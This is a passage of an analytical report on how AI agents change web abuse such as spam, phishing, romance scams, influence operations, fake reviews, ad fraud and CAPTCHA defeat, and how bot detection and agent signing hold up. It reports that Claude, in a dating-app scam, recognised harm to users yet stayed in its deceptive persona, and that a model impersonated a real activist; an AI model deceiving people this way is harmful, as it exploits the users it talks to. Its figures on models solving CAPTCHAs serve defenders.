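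Payment networks are building ways for agents to identify themselves, which would let shops pick out some of these orders. Until then, the useful evidence is whatever doesn't depend on how the order was typed, such as the account's history, earlier deliveries to the same address, and the owner's answer when the shop asks her to confirm the order.

Criminals are interested in agents. Visa found a 477% increase in mentions of "AI agent" on underground forums, but people may mention a tool without using it. UK Finance and the EBA divide card fraud by the kind of payment, not by whether a person or a program placed the order. UK Finance's figures end in 2025 and the EBA's in 2024, before Meta's Muse brought shopping agents to millions of people. To calculate a fraud rate for agents' purchases, card issuers would need to record whether a program was involved in each purchase and whether the purchase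 turned out to be fraudulent.

Even with good records, some frauds involving agents would be hard to classify. UK Finance calls a fraud "unauthorised" when a third party carries it out, and "authorised" when the account holder is tricked into paying. Suppose a runner tells her agent to find the cheapest running shoes in size 42, and a fake shop tricks the agent into paying for shoes that don't exist. She authorised the agent but never saw the shop. In Britain, banks refund nearly all victims of unauthorised card fraud, while across the European Economic Area, customers bore about 85% of the losses on fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, mostly because they had been tricked into making them. Whether she gets her money back could therefore depend on how her bank classifies the fraud.

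## Spam, fake engagement and ad fraud

Language models may change spamming (OAT-017) more than any other threat on OWASP's list, because spam depends on text that somebody will read and believe, and a model can write that for a fraction of a cent. Abuse of login pages and checkouts requires things a model can't supply, such as a working password or a helper who will accept parcels. Skewing (OAT-016) and ad fraud (OAT-003) are related to spamming. Skewing distorts a site's counts and ratings, while ad fraud distorts the counts that determine what advertisers pay.

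### Why repeated text was easy to stop

OWASP's *OAT-017 Spamming* covers advertisements, malware and posts that exist only to bury other posts, along with planted reviews.

Spammers used to choose between cheap text and convincing text. At the hundredth of a cent per attempt assumed earlier, a script could post one message 100,000 times for $10. But after 100 copies, a filter could recognize the message and delete the rest, so the 100 that got through would have cost ten cents each. Paying people to write 100,000 different messages would have cost far more than most spam earns.

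Suppose a spammer uses a model to write each of 100,000 messages afresh, at 0.04 cents per message. This raises the cost of the campaign from $10 to $50, but the filter no longer has a repeated sentence to look for. If other signs, such as the age of the accounts, still stop 90% of the messages, 10,000 get through. The cost of each message that gets through falls from 10 cents to half a cent.

Even if a language model words each spam message differently, the messages still have to direct readers to a link, phone number or payment account. If 10,000 messages link to one fake shoe shop, a filter can block the shop's address, and the spammer has to pay for a new one. Filters that look for these shared details should therefore remain more effective than filters that look for shared wording.

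The best measurements of the change come from email, which mostly falls outside OWASP's list. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security firm Barracuda ran software that recognises AI-written text on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails. They assumed people had written everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which let them measure how often the software wrongly flagged human writing. By April 2025, AI was generating 51% of spam, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). The researchers put the share at about 14% for business email compromise, where criminals had more reason to write carefully by hand.

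Barracuda sells email security, and the researchers could study only emails that it had detected. If AI-written spam evades filters more often than human-written spam, the true AI-written share is higher than the study found. The lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails, not to change their strategies.

Spamming made up 7.9% of the malicious traffic that DataDome recorded on websites in the year to June 2026, slightly more than credential stuffing (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). Request counts can't show whether a language model wrote the spam.

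### What a personal message is worth

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested personalized phishing emails on 7,741 email addresses at a university as part of its phishing-awareness training. Some people received a generic email, and others received one based on web search results about them. A person wrote some emails of each kind, and a model wrote the rest.

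| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personal, written by a model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personal, written by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues report 10.0% for the model's personal emails because they divided by the number sent, not the number delivered.

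The model was no better than a person at writing one email for everybody, but it could write a different one for each recipient much more cheaply. An experienced security researcher spent seven minutes on each personalized email, while the models took about 45 seconds and cost less than three cents per email. If the researcher's time cost $20 an hour, each click on their emails would cost almost $10, compared with about 29 cents for the model's.

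Personal emails aren't the better choice for every spammer. A hundred of them cost about $3 and win about six more clicks than a hundred generic ones, or 50 cents per extra click. A spammer with a million other addresses to try can get clicks far more cheaply by sending more generic emails. That doesn't work for someone trying to get into one particular organisation, because it has a limited number of employees. On these figures, personal phishing of ordinary staff is therefore newly feasible.

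The experiment probably overstates how many such emails would get through, because the university let them past its spam filter. But it may understate how many people would click, since the university had warned everyone about phishing a week before the first emails went out. Surprisingly, people with the most public information about them clicked only about half as often as those with the least. When the model had more information about someone, it paraphrased more and used fewer recognisable details.

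### Scams that answer back

Sending the first message has always been the cheap part of a scam. Someone then has to answer the replies, sometimes for weeks.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends a victim by text and later steers them to a fake investment site. They interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers whom criminal groups had trafficked into compounds in Southeast Asia. In a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust through scripted chat. Senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money. From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT daily. They used it mostly to translate, polish or draft messages that a worker then sent.

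To find out whether a model could hold the conversation alone, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers each chat for a week with a person and a model, believing both were people. On the last day each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% (about ten people) did so for the model, compared with 18% (about four) for the person. However, the human partners had only six hours of training, and they recommended a puzzle app while the model recommended a productivity app, which may have been easier to justify. Installing a free app is also a much smaller request than investing one's savings.

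Automated conversation costs a scammer less than paid staff, but insiders said that at 2025 prices it still cost more than trafficked workers. Gressel and colleagues expect that to change as model prices fall and police raid more scam compounds.

Anthropic found that an app studio in China had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. At two messages a minute, that would take almost 20,000 hours, or two weeks of full-time work for about 245 people. Users in the United States saw roughly three AI personas for every real person and bought credits to keep matching and messaging.

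The studio still hired people to make the apps look genuine by doing what Claude couldn't, such as making live video calls and following users on social media. A weaker model suggested replies to these workers, who only had to tap one.

The deception was hard to see in any single conversation because the studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-playing app. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness, but stayed in character. Similarly, Gressel and colleagues found that three widely used content filters flagged none of their romance-baiting conversations. Friendly messages aren't harmful individually, so detecting the scam requires information about who is sending them and what happens to the money.

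Other frauds in Anthropic's report accompanied break-ins. The operator who searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords also ran an online shop selling stolen card records. In another scheme, a lookalike page sent victims through a real identity check, and the operator kept the verified session and the documents. A shop that asks new customers for identity documents can't assume that the person who finishes signing up is the one who showed the documents.

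OpenAI's cases involve the same kinds of scam, usually with people doing more of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, whose operators combined an automated chatbot with prompts typed by hand. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described a Cambodian group that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. Bîzgă's *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* (2026) reports that the group used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate conversations, write promotional material and help with internal operations. It also reports signs of forced labour.

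OpenAI observed in 2025 that the people it banned were mostly adding AI to their existing ways of working, not designing new ones around it. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a Cambodian scam network as an example. The dating studio seems to have gone further toward designing its work around AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic publish selected cases, so their reports don't show how many scams now depend on a model.

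These scams are also hard to fit into OWASP's list. Suppose a runner complains about a late refund in the shoe shop's review section, and somebody posing as the refund desk replies and moves the conversation to a messaging app. Three weeks later the runner sends the impostor $2,000. The shop can record one spam post, which it may have deleted the same day. The messaging company sees a friendly chat, and the bank sees a payment the customer approved. Gressel and colleagues found that scammers move promising targets to encrypted apps early, partly to escape a platform's safeguards. OpenAI began its Cambodian investigation only after a lead from WhatsApp.

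The dating apps fit even less well. In OWASP's threats, users harm a site with automation, but here the studio owned the apps and used automation against their users.

### Nine influence operations

OWASP lists fake news among its examples of spamming, so its definition can cover political content. An influence operation tries to manipulate public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic describes nine that used Claude and rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stayed in one community on one platform, to Category Six, for the widest spread.

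| Who ran it, according to Anthropic | What Claude did | What people did | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | Wrote radio scripts, posts and staff contracts | Chose the talking points and broadcast the scripts | Four |
| French advertising agency | Wrote or rewrote at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Set up the sites and took paying clients' sides | Two |
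| Istanbul technology company, targeting Malaysia | Built software to profile voters and run about 1,000 fake accounts | Marketed the platform and sought a government contract | Two |
| Workers for Russian state media | Drafted articles and broadcast captions | Edited the drafts and published them through established outlets | No rating |
| People working for three Iranian state institutions | Wrote campaign plans, manuals and posts | Directed the campaigns and repackaged official material | Three |
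| One operator in Bangladesh | Invented at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Rotated through 29 accounts and set the political line | Three |
| People linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK | Posed as a real activist in live chats | Reviewed and approved content | Two |
| One operator in Kenya | Wrote tweets in batches of 50 | Supplied topics, talking points and hashtags | One |
| Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Wrote reports, and testimony intended for the UN | Funded a network of about 300 influencer accounts | Three |

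The operations that reached the most people already had an outlet, such as a radio station or a state broadcaster. The French agency published in about 20 languages but got little visible response. The size of the audience limits what a propaganda operator gains from more output, roughly as access to money mules limits what a card fraudster gains. But the ratings may be low partly because Anthropic banned several accounts before the operators had built an audience.

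OpenAI's later cases are consistent with this. *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) covers a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists and mass commenting. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the material from the Russians' fake research centre came from local staff who didn't know whom they were working for.

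Investigators could connect the accounts in these networks by their timing and infrastructure even where each post was worded differently. The French agency's sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other and ran on shared hosting, and most of their commenting accounts were created in the same two months.

The chats in which Claude posed as an activist are more worrying for anyone trying to recognise spam. The operators had it study about 8,400 of the activist's posts to copy his style, then talk politics with his contacts inside Iran. Contacts who knew him might find no odd phrase or strange link to warn them. People could always impersonate an activist by hand, but few had time to read that many posts first.

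### Reviews, votes and likes

OWASP's *OAT-016 Skewing* covers both public metrics, such as likes, poll results or a visitor count, and hidden ones, such as a company's usage statistics.

A vote or a like contains no text, so a model can't make it more convincing. In a Malaysian political example, the Istanbul company's dashboard let its operators set how many artificial views each target should receive, and someone requested a million for the prime minister's account. Claude helped write the software, but ordinary automation presumably supplied the views, and the totals on the dashboard were the operators' own figures. Faking votes and likes is *little changed*, except that agents can make the accounts behind them look more natural.

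Fake written reviews combine skewing with spamming. If the shoe shop has 200 reviews averaging 4.6 stars, fifty one-star reviews would pull the average down to about 3.9. At the invented prices used for fake accounts, agents would cut the cost of fifty convincing reviewers from about $250 to $10.50. A determined rival could have paid either amount, so agents make this abuse cheaper rather than newly feasible. Readers would struggle to spot the fakes, since *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor language models could tell AI-written product reviews from real ones.

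Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for signs that language models help people fake reviews. They used 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate companies. They compared reviews from just before and after OpenAI cut its prices or released a model, rather than trying to identify individual AI-written reviews. Trustpilot marks reviews as verified when it has linked them to a confirmed transaction or experience, which makes them harder to fake. If a model release helped people fake reviews, unverified reviews should have changed more than verified ones.

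In the week after these dates, unverified reviews turned more negative than verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. The effect was modest, and strongest for the companies with the fewest and the most reviews. New models drove it, while price cuts did not. This makes sense because a 150-word review already cost only about 0.04 cents to generate at OpenAI's March 2023 price, so further cuts saved fakers almost nothing. Better models could help them write more believable reviews.

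Lerman and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that companies used AI to attack competitors. They acknowledge that Trustpilot's filters may catch self-praise more often, leaving the attacks more visible. Genuine customers may also have used the new models to write their complaints, and because the method relies on timing, it can't distinguish these from attacks by rivals. Two of the ten dates involved only OpenAI's realtime models, which are built for live conversation and seem an odd choice for writing reviews.

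Trustpilot reports removing about 6% of reviews as fake each year, and its automated systems find about 82% of those. The share removed has stayed fairly steady while language models have improved, which could mean that faking hasn't grown or that the filters miss more of it. Lerman and colleagues had access only to reviews that had not been removed, and say they can't estimate how many are AI-written.

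The shop can raise the price of a fake review much more easily than it can recognise one. If only buyers may post, fifty fake reviewers have to order a pair each at $130, which ties up $6,500. The shop should also remove reviews of returned pairs, or the rival will get the money back and keep the reviews.

### Clicks with nobody watching

Advertisers usually pay each time a website displays their advertisement or each time a visitor clicks on it. According to OWASP's *OAT-003 Ad Fraud*, the people who falsify those counts include site owners, who may want to earn more, and competitors, who may want to use up an advertiser's budget.

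Agents cost too much for most of this abuse. If a dishonest site owner earns $2 per thousand ad displays, each display brings in 0.2 cents, half the lowest median cost of an agent's task in nekuda's tests. A click that pays 50 cents would easily cover the agent's cost, but a script can click too, so the agent earns more only where an advertising network catches scripts and misses agents. Faking displays and clicks is *little changed*.

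Agents can complete paid surveys for about 11 cents each. Some advertisers pay perhaps $20 for each person who fills in an enquiry form, so using agents to submit forms for invented people is probably also *newly feasible*, at least against small advertisers.

Agents used for legitimate purposes cause a separate problem, because advertising views and clicks are counted on the assumption that a person is looking. For example, a runner asks her agent to find the best price for a pair of shoes, and it opens a page with a banner and clicks a sponsored link. The banner's advertiser may pay for a display that no person saw, and so get nothing for its money. The sponsored shop pays for a click made on behalf of a real customer, who may buy. Neither event is ad fraud under OWASP's definition, because nobody has falsified anything.

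How much an agent's ad click hurts the advertiser depends on how often agents buy. Suppose a shoe shop pays 50 cents a click, and 1,000 people click. If 2% of them buy, at a profit of $30 each before advertising, the shop makes $600 and pays $500 for the ads. Now add 300 clicks from agents that only compare prices. The bill rises to $650, and the campaign loses $50. If those agents bought as often as people do, the campaign would make $130. Shops have reason to expect the loss for now, because agents still seem to browse much more than they buy.

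Industry figures give only a rough idea of the scale. Rijo reports that AI agents sent 1.25% of the requests on DataDome's network in the year to June 2026. That is fewer than two for every hundred that people sent, compared with about 36 for all bots together. Many bots fetch only a page's text and never load the advertisements, so requests overstate bots' effect on advertising counts. DataDome also measures traffic after other filters have removed some of the bots, which lowers the figures.

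DataDome benefits if advertisers distrust their reports. Its traffic is also a poor place to look for ad fraud, because a site owner who fakes clicks for income has no reason to hire a company that would block them. Rijo lists eight kinds of abuse from DataDome's data that together make up nearly all its malicious traffic, and ad fraud isn't among them.

An advertiser can avoid much of the problem by paying for sales instead of clicks, because an order is worth the same whether a person or an agent placed it. This moves the risk to the publisher, which earns nothing when an agent views the advertisement but doesn't buy. A newspaper funded by banner advertisements can't accept those terms as easily, because it sells its readers' attention.

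## How well bot detection holds up against agents

Newspapers that sell advertising and shops that want their limited-edition shoes to reach runners have to tell people from software. The best-known tool for this is the CAPTCHA, a test that visitors must pass to continue. OWASP's list includes CAPTCHA defeat (OAT-009). It is usually a step toward another threat, such as credential stuffing or fake accounts, since a solved CAPTCHA is of little use by itself.

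OWASP's *OAT-009 CAPTCHA Defeat* covers tests that use pictures, sounds, small games or arithmetic. The methods it mentions for finding the answer include image-reading software, a database of images prepared in advance, and "human farms", where people are paid to solve tests. Abusers could therefore get past CAPTCHAs long before language models existed by passing them to people. An archived OWASP testing guide advises developers to treat a CAPTCHA only as "rate limiting" protection. On that view, it slows abuse and makes it more expensive, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the visitor is human.

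### What each layer observes and assumes

A rate limit counts requests from one source, such as a network address or an account, and refuses any above a set number. It relies on abuse being frequent and coming from few sources. If the shoe shop allows 20 login attempts an hour from each address, trying a million stolen passwords from one address would take almost six years. Spread over 10,000 addresses, the same attack would take five hours. A rate limit also doesn't stop an agent that posts one false review a day, because a keen customer could be just as active.

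Defenders who use address reputation check whether a visitor's IP address belongs to a data centre, an office or a home, and whether abuse has come from it before. They assume that customers browse from homes and phones while bots run in data centres. Agents weaken this assumption, because Meta's Muse visits mostly from cloud servers on behalf of ordinary customers, while other agents run on their users' own computers and reach the shop through a home connection. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) points out that neither the address nor the browser's declared name distinguishes an agent on its user's own computer from the user.

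A browser fingerprint is a set of traits that a site can read from the visitor's browser, such as screen size, installed fonts and operating system. Defenders look for traits typical of automation and for combinations that no real device would have. This method relies on bots running in unusual browsers, but most agents use an ordinary one. Abusers can also suppress or imitate the traits, and requests sent straight to a shop's servers may bypass the code that reads them, as Pogorelec explains. In DataDome's sample of malicious traffic, 21.5% came from what the company calls "payload forgers", which it caught only with more advanced checks.

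Behavioral checks record how visitors type, scroll and move the mouse, and how quickly and in what order they open pages. These checks are based on the assumption that software acts more mechanically than people do. *Whose Agent Are You?* describes a method that also uses the timing of an agent's network traffic, which a site can measure without tracking mouse movements.

A challenge gives the visitor a task. According to *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2019), a draft from the web standards body W3C, the task is assumed to be fairly easy for people and nearly impossible for robots.

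A score-based check rates visitors without giving them a task. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 observes the session in the background and gives it a score from 0 to 1, and the site decides what to do with low scores. The default threshold is 0.5. This approach relies on honest visitors having signs of trust that abusers can't easily get. Providers adopted such checks largely because puzzles drive customers away, according to Ousat and colleagues. They looked for four common defenses on the home pages of 350,174 popular sites and found them on 35,786. reCAPTCHA v3 made up 67% of what they detected, so score-based checks are now the most common kind.

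### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria measured how much two of these layers, fingerprints and behavior, reveal about a visitor. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and posting in a forum. Seven agents, including products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, each made 1,000 visits, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. They then trained a program to tell from the recorded traits whether a visitor was a person or an agent, and if an agent, which one.

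The program scored about 0.8 using browser traits alone, on a scale where 1 means no mistakes. Three of the agents sometimes had identical fingerprints because they ran in similar browsers on the same computer. The program scored above 0.999 using behavior alone. The students typed more slowly and unevenly than any agent and moved the mouse continuously, while every agent's pointer jumped straight to its target.

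Those near-perfect scores depended on training the program on the same tasks. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score for behavior alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. A shop that relied on behavior would probably have to retrain its detector whenever it changed its pages much, just as scrapers used to need updating when a site changed.

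Using both kinds of evidence, the program also needed about a minute of observation before its accuracy levelled off. That is fast enough for a review form or a checkout at the end of a visit, but a credential stuffer may be on a login page for only a second.

None of the seven agents was trying to hide, and the program could recognise only agents it had encountered before. The differences in typing and clicking come mostly from the harness, which its developer can change. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria expect the gap between agents and people to narrow.

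In a comparison test, Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots fully blocked one of seven agents, probably because it identifies itself. The other six finished all the tasks. Cloudflare's paid products may do better.

### Which puzzles models still fail

Models now solve most CAPTCHAs that only test recognition. In *MCA-Bench* (2025), they passed more than 96% of simple tasks but as few as 2.5% of those that required moving things on the screen or several steps of reasoning.

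Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, gave seven models 378 puzzles of 18 types and compared the answers with stored solutions. The models did well at picking out animals and matching objects. The average success rate was below 20% on six types: placing a dot at an exact spot, clicking icons in order, picking the largest area, selecting the right patches of an image, matching a rotation, and adding up dice. However, GPT-5 solved half of the rotation puzzles after seeing two worked examples.

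The models often reasoned correctly but still gave wrong answers. In one puzzle, GPT-5 described how to follow a road to its end, then chose a point more than 700 pixels away. In another, it added up dice totalling 69 and got 92. Wang, Zhu and colleagues used these weaknesses to redesign the animal puzzle so that it required counting and precise pointing. The best models' success rate fell from over 95% to zero.

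A model's low success rate on puzzles protects a site less than it seems to if visitors can retry. A model that solves a type of puzzle 20% of the time has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) went further in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* and designed 27 new types of puzzle. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, taking 31 seconds on average, while the best model solved 5.9% and cost $3,122 to run. That is roughly $100 per solved puzzle if the model attempted all 519 puzzles, or $390 if it attempted only the smaller set of 135. Part of the gap between people and models arises because the researchers kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly strong model, failed it at least 70% of the time and people nearly always passed. The result is good evidence that puzzles easy for people and hard for models existed in early 2026, but weaker evidence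 that they will stay hard for models.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on ten types of puzzle, including the sliders and jigsaws that need careful dragging. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the ordinary versions and 62% of harder ones. Clicking icons in the right order was still its weakest task, at 55.5%. Developers have since released stronger models, so a site can't rely on these figures as a current limit.

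For eight of the puzzle types in the same benchmark, Song and colleagues also required the recorded clicks and drags to fit a genuine attempt to solve the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 88% to 24%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average of any model, at 45%. Checking how a visitor solves a puzzle may therefore stay useful for longer than making the picture harder. However, such checks could also reject people who use a keyboard instead of a mouse, because their input is unusual too.

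### Live defenses on a test site

Offline tests show whether a model can find the answer to a challenge, but a live defense may reject a visitor despite a correct answer, or never present a challenge. Ousat and colleagues therefore built seven login pages, each protected by a version of one of four widely used defenses, and left them online for more than eight months before the final tests.

The first tests covered seven commercial services that solve challenges for paying customers, with 100 trials for each pairing of a service and a defense. A trial counted as a success only if the defense's provider confirmed it. The services succeeded nearly every time on the types of challenge they supported, but against reCAPTCHA v3 they succeeded in 23% of trials on average.

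The researchers also tested eight browser agents, with 20 trials for each setup. Perplexity's Comet declined every trial, citing concerns about bypassing a login process. Its result therefore reflects a policy rather than a lack of ability, and such a policy protects a shop only from people who have no other agent. Results for the others varied with the agent and the defense. The researchers conclude that abusers can also obtain the trust signals available to ordinary users.

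That conclusion follows from how score-based checks work, so it probably holds beyond the test site, but the individual success rates may not. The test pages had little traffic, and a provider's scores can change over time and differ between sites. With only 20 trials, an agent that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%, which would be enough for an abuser who can keep trying. A busy shop would also have evidence that these login pages lacked, such as a customer's past orders.

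### What a challenge costs an abuser

The prices that Ousat and colleagues found run from $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 challenges, depending on the service and the type. For an abuser, a challenge is therefore a small charge on each attempt, like the fifth of a cent in the earlier example of bulk logins. Applied to three of the invented jobs from earlier sections, it has very different effects:

| Job | Attempts | Profit with no challenge | At $0.10 per 1,000 | At $5 per 1,000 |
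|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing stolen passwords with a script | 1,000,000 | $1,900 | $1,800 | −$3,100 |
| Entering the shoe draw with fake accounts kept by an agent | 300 | $503 | $503 | $502 |
| Filling in surveys for $2 of credit with an agent | 1,000 | $1,890 | $1,890 | $1,885 |

The password job becomes unprofitable once solving challenges costs more than $1.90 per 1,000, which is within the range of published prices. Challenges can therefore still deter bulk abuse, particularly if the shop uses a type that is expensive to solve. Like any small charge, they hardly affect the other two jobs.

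A score-based check is a greater obstacle to the password job. If only 23% of attempts get past it and the abuser also pays for failures, the job stops being profitable when the price reaches 36 cents per 1,000 attempts. Even at the highest price, the check would add only about two cents to the cost of each fake account.

On cost alone, agents change CAPTCHA defeat little, because abusers can still hire people to solve the puzzles. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which human solvers charged 0.5 to 2 cents a puzzle and got 80% to 90% right. For the puzzle types that models handled well, they estimated the model's cost at under 10 cents per success, and for the hardest types at 10 to 100 times more. A puzzle that no model could solve would raise an abuser's costs only to the price of a few seconds of human work.

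The delay that solving services add can matter more to an attacker than their price. In the tests by Ousat and colleagues, the services typically took between 14 and 90 seconds to solve a challenge, depending on its type. A scalper's script that would otherwise check out in one second loses much of its lead over customers, though they have to solve the challenge too. This works only if the shop accepts each solution once and only for the request that prompted it, which the researchers recommend in any case. They also advise sites to treat a completed challenge as weak evidence that a visitor is a person.

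Abusers are evidently willing to pay to get past bot detection. Ousat and colleagues cite an analysis by Kasada, a firm that sells bot detection, of 22 groups that specialise in credential stuffing. The groups used solving services and disguised their addresses in 65% of the attacks, and 85% of the organisations they attacked already had some form of bot detection.

### Two-thirds of popular sites

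Many sites have no such defense, at least on their home pages. In June 2026, DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to the home pages of 21,491 popular sites in 15 industries. It found that 65.3% of the sites let all ten through without a block or a challenge, and 2.4% stopped all ten. Only 5.5% stopped all the basic bots.

DataDome sells the protection these sites lacked, but the larger problem is that it tested home pages, which most owners want everyone to read, including search engines and customers' agents. The things worth protecting are mostly on other pages, and owners usually put their CAPTCHAs there. Ousat and colleagues warned that their own crawl of home pages missed many defenses for this reason. A small shop that leaves its home page open and protects its checkout might be doing exactly the right thing, but DataDome would count it as unprotected. Many popular sites also have no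 logins, payments or scarce goods to protect.

The trend over time is also hard to read. The share of fully protected sites was 8.4% in 2024 and 2.8% in 2025, but the 2026 test included more kinds of bot, so stopping all of them was harder. The share of sites that stopped none also rose, from 61.2% in DataDome's *key findings 2025 global bot security report* (2025). The extra bots can't explain that rise, since they gave each site more chances to stop at least one. It may come from the sample, which Rijo reports grew from 16,948 sites to 21,491, so it could include more sites with little to protect.

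The test counted only bots let in, and not customers kept out. A site that turned away every visitor would have got full marks.

### What honest visitors pay

Even an accurate check can block more customers than abusers when abusers are rare. Suppose the shoe shop gets 10,000 visits a day, 100 of them from abusers, and its check catches 95% of abusers while wrongly flagging 2% of everyone else. It blocks 95 abusers and 198 customers. During the Friday sale, when perhaps half of the 10,000 visits come from resellers' bots, the same check blocks 4,750 bots and 100 customers. The shop therefore has good reason to use a strict check during the sale and a lenient one on ordinary days, or to ask suspicious visitors a further question instead of blocking them.

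A customer's agent counts as a customer in those figures, and a check that looks for software would always block it. According to Pogorelec, a defender has to look at the sequence, speed, volume and context of a visitor's actions to tell such an agent from a thief's.

Puzzles cost honest visitors more than they cost abusers. People needed 31 seconds to solve the new puzzles designed by Liu and colleagues, and that time is worth about 17 cents at $20 an hour. An abuser pays at most half a cent per challenge at the published prices, and even a hired solver at two cents would cost much less than 17 cents. The comparison is rough, because ordinary puzzles may take less time, but a shop would have to save a great deal on fraud to justify showing one to every customer.

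Bot checks can shut out customers with disabilities. A blind customer can't solve a picture puzzle, and a sound version doesn't help if she is also hard of hearing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may burden people with disabilities more than others and that their own designs need further work on this. Behavioral checks can cause a similar problem less visibly. Someone who navigates by keyboard or dictates text may never move a mouse and may enter whole sentences at once, as several of the agents in the student experiment did. The 56 students were undergraduates at one university, so the experiment can't show how often such a detector would mistake a disabled or elderly customer for a program. Customers who depend on an agent to use a shop are also shut out when a puzzle blocks the agent.

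Bot detection also reduces customers' privacy. Fingerprints and behavioral records can single out an individual, and score-based checks judge visitors on signals gathered in the background, which few customers know about. A visitor who blocks tracking gives the check less to go on and may get a lower score as a result. Puzzles have their own faults, but customers can see them and decide whether the purchase is worth the effort.

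Ousat and colleagues suggest tying trust to a particular device, using checks that phone makers already provide, so that an abuser can't easily transfer that trust to another device. This would raise the abuser's costs more than a harder puzzle would, but it could shut out people with old or unusual devices, and it would give phone and operating-system makers more say over who can shop online. The check also can't show whether the device's owner or her agent is placing an order, though an honest agent could identify itself by signing its requests.

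## Agent identity and limits on what visitors can do

When an agent signs its requests, a shop can check the agent's name, so the shop has less need to guess from mouse movements whether a person is present. A shop can also limit what any visitor can do, even if the visitor gives no name or a false one.

### How an agent signs a request

The main proposal for signing is Web Bot Auth, which a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is developing. Meunier and Major (2026), who work for Cloudflare and Google, set out the current draft in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Like a passkey, the method uses a private key and a public key, but the agent's operator, not the customer, holds the private key.

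1. The operator creates the two keys, keeps the private one, and publishes the public one at a web address it controls.
2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign a short text. This contains at least the shop's domain name, the address of the public key, the time of signing and an expiry time.
3. The agent sends the signature with the request, along with the key's address and a list of what the signature covers.
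4. The shop fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks that the signature matches.
5. If it does, the shop can treat the address as the agent's name, and log, limit, admit or block it.

The shop can do this with an agent it has never dealt with before. The operator can also replace its keys without losing its reputation, because the shop identifies it by its address.

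Someone who obtained a signed request could reuse its signature. The minimum signature covers the shop's domain but not the page, so one from a product page would also work on the checkout until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. An agent can also sign the exact page and the type of request, and a shop could reasonably require this at the checkout. The signature still doesn't cover what the agent typed into a form unless the agent adds a digest, a short code computed from the contents.

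A valid signature proves only that someone with a key from that address signed the request. According to Meunier and Major, it does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorized the request. A reseller could register a domain, publish a key and sign two hundred orders for shoes, then move to another domain when the shop blocked the first. Signing therefore helps mainly with operators that care about their reputation.

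A shop can't tell from a missing signature whether a visitor is legitimate, since most requests are unsigned, including those from customers browsing at home and those from thieves' scripts. A shop that refused all unsigned visitors would refuse nearly all its customers.

A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which an operator states its agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate. A shop could hold a crawler to the rate on its card, but the operator can put anything on the card.

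Adoption is at an early stage. According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, OpenAI was signing requests in March 2026 and Google was experimenting with it, while Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and the hosting company Vercel were checking signatures. Akamai's network also checks signatures before requests reach a customer's site, and the customer decides whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the agent, according to the company's *Redefine Trust Web Bot Authentication*. The working group planned to submit finished specifications by the end of April 2026, but the September text is still a draft. DataDome found that 80% of AI agents rely on the easily copied user-agent line, which suggests that most don't sign their requests.

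### Telling agents the rules

Even if a shop knows an agent's name, the agent still needs a way to find out what the shop allows. Marro and colleagues propose a permission manifest, a file called agent-permissions.json that a site puts at a standard address. The site can use it to list which links and buttons agents may use, how often, and whether a person must confirm first. The site can also add instructions in ordinary language and point agents to a direct interface if it has one. The shoe shop could let agents follow any link, require the customer's confirmation before payment, and bar agents from the review form.

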